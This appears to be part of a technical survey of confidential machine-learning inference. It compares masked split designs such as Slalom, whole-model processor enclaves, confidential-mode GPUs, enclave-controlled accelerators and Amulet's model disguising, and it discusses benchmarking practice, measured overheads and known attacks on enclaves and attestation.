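A benchmark should measure the speed a system can sustain, not just its speed with a full supply of corrections. The tester should run the benchmark long enough to use up and replace the supply several times, and include the offline work in the total. Averages can hide delays to requests that arrive just after a restart or when the supply is empty, so the tester should also report the median and the slowest few percent. The tests in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) raise the number of simultaneous requests until the server is saturated. An operator can use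 the results of such tests to decide how much spare capacity to reserve.

The protected and unprotected runs should differ only in the protection. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) used the same machine, disks and GPUs for both and rebooted between runs. An earlier test without these controls showed a 16% slowdown on a workload that really slows by 2%, because previous jobs had left the GPU in a bad state. They also avoided the GPU's usual event timers, which can return negative times in confidential mode.

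A split system should have to beat an enclave that runs the whole model and has enough memory, all the available processor cores and access to the processor's matrix instructions. A second comparison, with the unprotected GPU, shows how much the protection still slows inference.

### Slalom's results by these standards

Tramèr and Boneh report how many times more images per second Slalom processed than the enclave alone:

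| Network | Masks only | Masks and result checks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet without the activation inside each separable convolution | 5.0 | 4.1 |

The enclave ran on one thread of an Intel Core i7-6700, a four-core desktop processor, and the GPU was an Nvidia TITAN XP. The figures exclude offline work that would cancel the gain under a steady load. The private ResNet runs are even weaker evidence because they lacked proper corrections.

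Part of the gain on VGG16 comes from SGX's small memory. When Tramèr and Boneh repeated the test on the same processor outside SGX, masks and checks together gave a speed-up of 8.1, compared with 10.7 inside SGX. Using more threads wouldn't necessarily reduce the gain further, because with four threads outside SGX, checking a matrix product sped up more than computing it did.

Slalom ran at 10.7 times the enclave's speed, but the unprotected GPU was more than 50 times faster than the enclave, so Slalom was still at least 4.7 times slower than the GPU. *Amulet* reports a 14-fold slowdown for Slalom on ResNet-18.

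Tramèr and Boneh also estimated energy use. Their processor drew 30 watts and their GPU 85, but the GPU accounted for at most 10% of the running time, so they assigned Slalom an average of 35.5 watts. On that basis, Slalom was 3.4 to 17.1 times as energy-efficient as the enclave alone, a range that includes runs without masks. The estimate leaves out the offline phase, and with that included, private inference would save no energy under a steady load.

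### The whole model in a modern enclave

An enclave that runs the whole model needs no masks, corrections or result checks, so an auditor has much less to examine. Enclaves used to have too little memory to run large models this way. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran complete Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights inside SGX and TDX. They used AMX, a set of matrix instructions in recent Intel server processors, and concluded that processor enclaves can be cheaper or more secure than GPUs with a confidential mode.

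AMX multiplies 8-bit integers and 16-bit floating-point numbers, which suits ordinary language models. It suits Slalom's corrections less well, because the masks have 24 bits and the results must be exact. The newer hardware therefore helps the enclave-only baseline more than the offline phase of a masked design.

An enclave is still much slower than a GPU, but splitting the work between them may not speed up inference much. SpliTEE was only about 1.7 times as fast as the TDX enclave alone, and it required a noise bank, a more complicated program and a weaker privacy guarantee. If the enclave baseline didn't use AMX, comparing against one that did would reduce the speedup further.

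### GPUs with a confidential mode

Nvidia's data-center GPUs have offered confidential computing since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The newer Blackwell GPUs offer it too. Google Cloud offers virtual machines with H100s in this mode. Phones and laptops generally don't have an equivalent.

Nvidia publishes few details of its confidential-computing mode, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works from patents, open-source driver code and experiments. The mode requires a virtual-machine enclave such as TDX or SEV-SNP. The driver in the enclave and a small processor on the GPU first agree on a secret, from which they derive encryption keys. All sensitive data is then encrypted when it crosses between the enclave and the GPU. Inside the GPU the data is unencrypted, so the GPU can run the whole model without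 masks, including softmax and attention. A hardware firewall keeps the host out of the memory that holds the data. The GPU also signs an attestation report with a key that traces back to one burned into the chip.

Published measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, report some of the larger losses:

| Source | GPU | Loss of inference speed |
|---|---|---|
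| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8%, less with larger batches and inputs |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | B200 | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13–27% |

*EnclaveX* (2026) confirms on an H200 that the loss shrinks as batches and inputs grow.

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's own arithmetic. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured large matrix products at 99.8% of normal speed. The losses come from communication with the enclave. Asad and Grunseid found that starting a GPU job takes 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In their simulation, one step of text generation, which starts about 181 jobs, took 2.41 times as long as without protection. Combining the jobs into a single CUDA graph, which the processor can start with one command, reduced the ratio to 1.04.

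Yin and Wang traced much of their loss to a feature of the serving software that copies data while other work continues. Confidential mode handles these copies one at a time, so the feature wastes time. Turning it off recovered 57% of the loss. Both pairs of researchers work for confidential-computing companies, and Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs. But even a 40% loss is small compared with SpliTEE's more than eightfold slowdown.

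Running a model on several GPUs can also require the user to trust software on the host. Yin and Wang ran confidential workloads on linked B300s, but the host manages the links with software that the attestation evidence doesn't cover, so a user can't verify it remotely.

### Attacks on the enclave underneath

An attack on the processor's enclave also defeats a confidential GPU that depends on it. TEE.fail, an attack from October 2025, uses a small device placed between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes and requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted secret keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. SecurityWeek reports that they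 could also use these keys to break GPU attestation. An operator could then run a user's workload on an unprotected GPU while the user's software accepts the attestation.

Intel (2025) lists its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the affected platforms and says that such physical attacks remain out of scope. A user who distrusts the server operator therefore can't rely on these processors for protection against such attacks. Splitting the model wouldn't help either, because the mask seed and the unmasked activations are in the enclave that the attack breaks. Masks would help only against a flaw confined to the GPU.

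Users also have to reach the right enclave. Many services use attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that secures web connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on how attackers can divert these connections, so that the user's software verifies a legitimate server but encrypts the data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp is among the affected systems. A split-inference service that relies on attested TLS would have the same problem.

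### Accelerators under the enclave's control

On phones and small boards, an enclave can take control of the existing accelerator. Moon, Kim and colleagues did this in *ASGARD* with the neural accelerator of a Rockchip RK3588S chip. A small trusted hypervisor runs beneath the operating system and gives a virtual-machine enclave direct access to the accelerator. The hypervisor also keeps other devices out of the enclave's memory and resets the accelerator when control changes.

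MobileNet ran 2.01% slower than without protection, and 4.333 times faster than a simulation of ShadowNet. The system was still 1.430 times faster when the simulation left out all of ShadowNet's disguising. On this chip, even masks that took no time wouldn't make the split competitive, because moving back and forth between the enclave and the accelerator takes too long.

The overhead is larger for models with operations that the accelerator doesn't support. Each time the accelerator reaches one of these operations, it interrupts the processor, which forces exits from the enclave. A small language decoder needed 38 exits and ran 33.88% slower than without protection. After Moon and colleagues grouped the unsupported operations together, the decoder needed 20 exits and ran 3.26% slower.

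TZ-LLM shares the same family of accelerator between TrustZone's two worlds. The full driver, more than 60,000 lines of code with its dependencies, stays in the normal world and schedules jobs. A driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world launches the protected ones. Before each protected job, it cuts the normal world off from the accelerator's controls, waits for any job in progress to finish, and only then lets the accelerator read secure memory. It also checks sequence numbers so the untrusted driver can't replay or reorder jobs.

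TZ-LLM loads and decrypts later layers while it computes earlier ones, to avoid reserving gigabytes of secure memory permanently. Compared with inference in the normal world using the same loading method, Wang and colleagues measured average overheads of 5.2% to 28.3% on time to first token and 1.3% to 4.9% on generation speed, depending on the model and task.

Both systems exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and Moon and colleagues also trust the software in TrustZone's secure world. Installing either system requires changing the hypervisor or the secure operating system, which a phone manufacturer can do but an app developer usually can't.

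### Disguising the model once

*Amulet* needs an enclave but no changes to the underlying system. The enclave disguises the whole model in advance, then handles only the input and output of each run. For a layer with input X and weights W, the GPU holds PXQ₁ and Q₁⁻¹WQ₂, where P, Q₁ and Q₂ are secret matrices. Their product is PXWQ₂, the layer's true output disguised in the form the next layer needs. If the GPU applied ReLU directly to PXWQ₂, removing P and Q₂ afterwards would not give the correct result. The GPU therefore converts PXWQ₂ into scaled values in a secret order, applies ReLU, and converts the result back.

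The reported speed of 8 to 9 times the enclave's was measured on a laptop with first-generation SGX, whose small memory slows the baseline. BERT and GPT-2 didn't fit into that enclave, so the figure covers only image classifiers. The method also increases the storage needed for ResNet-50 from 90 MB to 266 MB, mainly because each non-linear step needs several large matrices of its own.

The paper's proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals can't be right as stated. The entries of the secret matrices are real numbers between −1 and 1, and doubling every weight in W doubles every disguised weight, so the disguised weights reveal something about the size of the originals.

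The published formulas imply that attention leaks more, although the paper doesn't discuss this. For the value and output projections, the GPU holds N⁻¹W_vS and S⁻¹W_oN, where N and S are secret. Multiplying them cancels S and leaves N⁻¹(W_vW_o)N. This matrix has the same eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it doesn't turn) as W_vW_o, the product of the original weights. An attacker could compare them with the eigenvalues of public models to identify which one the company fine-tuned. Nobody appears to have tested whether the attacker could then recover the weights, but a builder shouldn't count on perfect secrecy.

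### Which approach to choose

| Approach | Conditions under which it is the better choice |
|---|---|
| Confidential GPU | A cloud service has Hopper or Blackwell GPUs and a steady load, and its users accept Nvidia's closed firmware |
| Whole model in the enclave | The model is small or requests are rare, or users don't want to trust any GPU |
| Accelerator under enclave control | The builder makes the device or controls its hypervisor or secure operating system |
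| *Amulet* | An app developer wants to make copying a model harder on devices with idle time, and can accept a disguise without a sound proof |
| Additive masks | The GPU has no confidential mode, requests come in bursts with idle time in between, and convolutions or projections make up most of the work |

A builder could also use masks on top of a confidential GPU, in case someone compromises the GPU but not the enclave. For Llama 3.2 3B, the enclave would send the GPU 113 masked arrays per token. Yin and Wang measured a setup time of about 330 microseconds for each copy to the GPU, so the sends alone would take about 37 milliseconds per token. The enclave would still have to prepare all the corrections.
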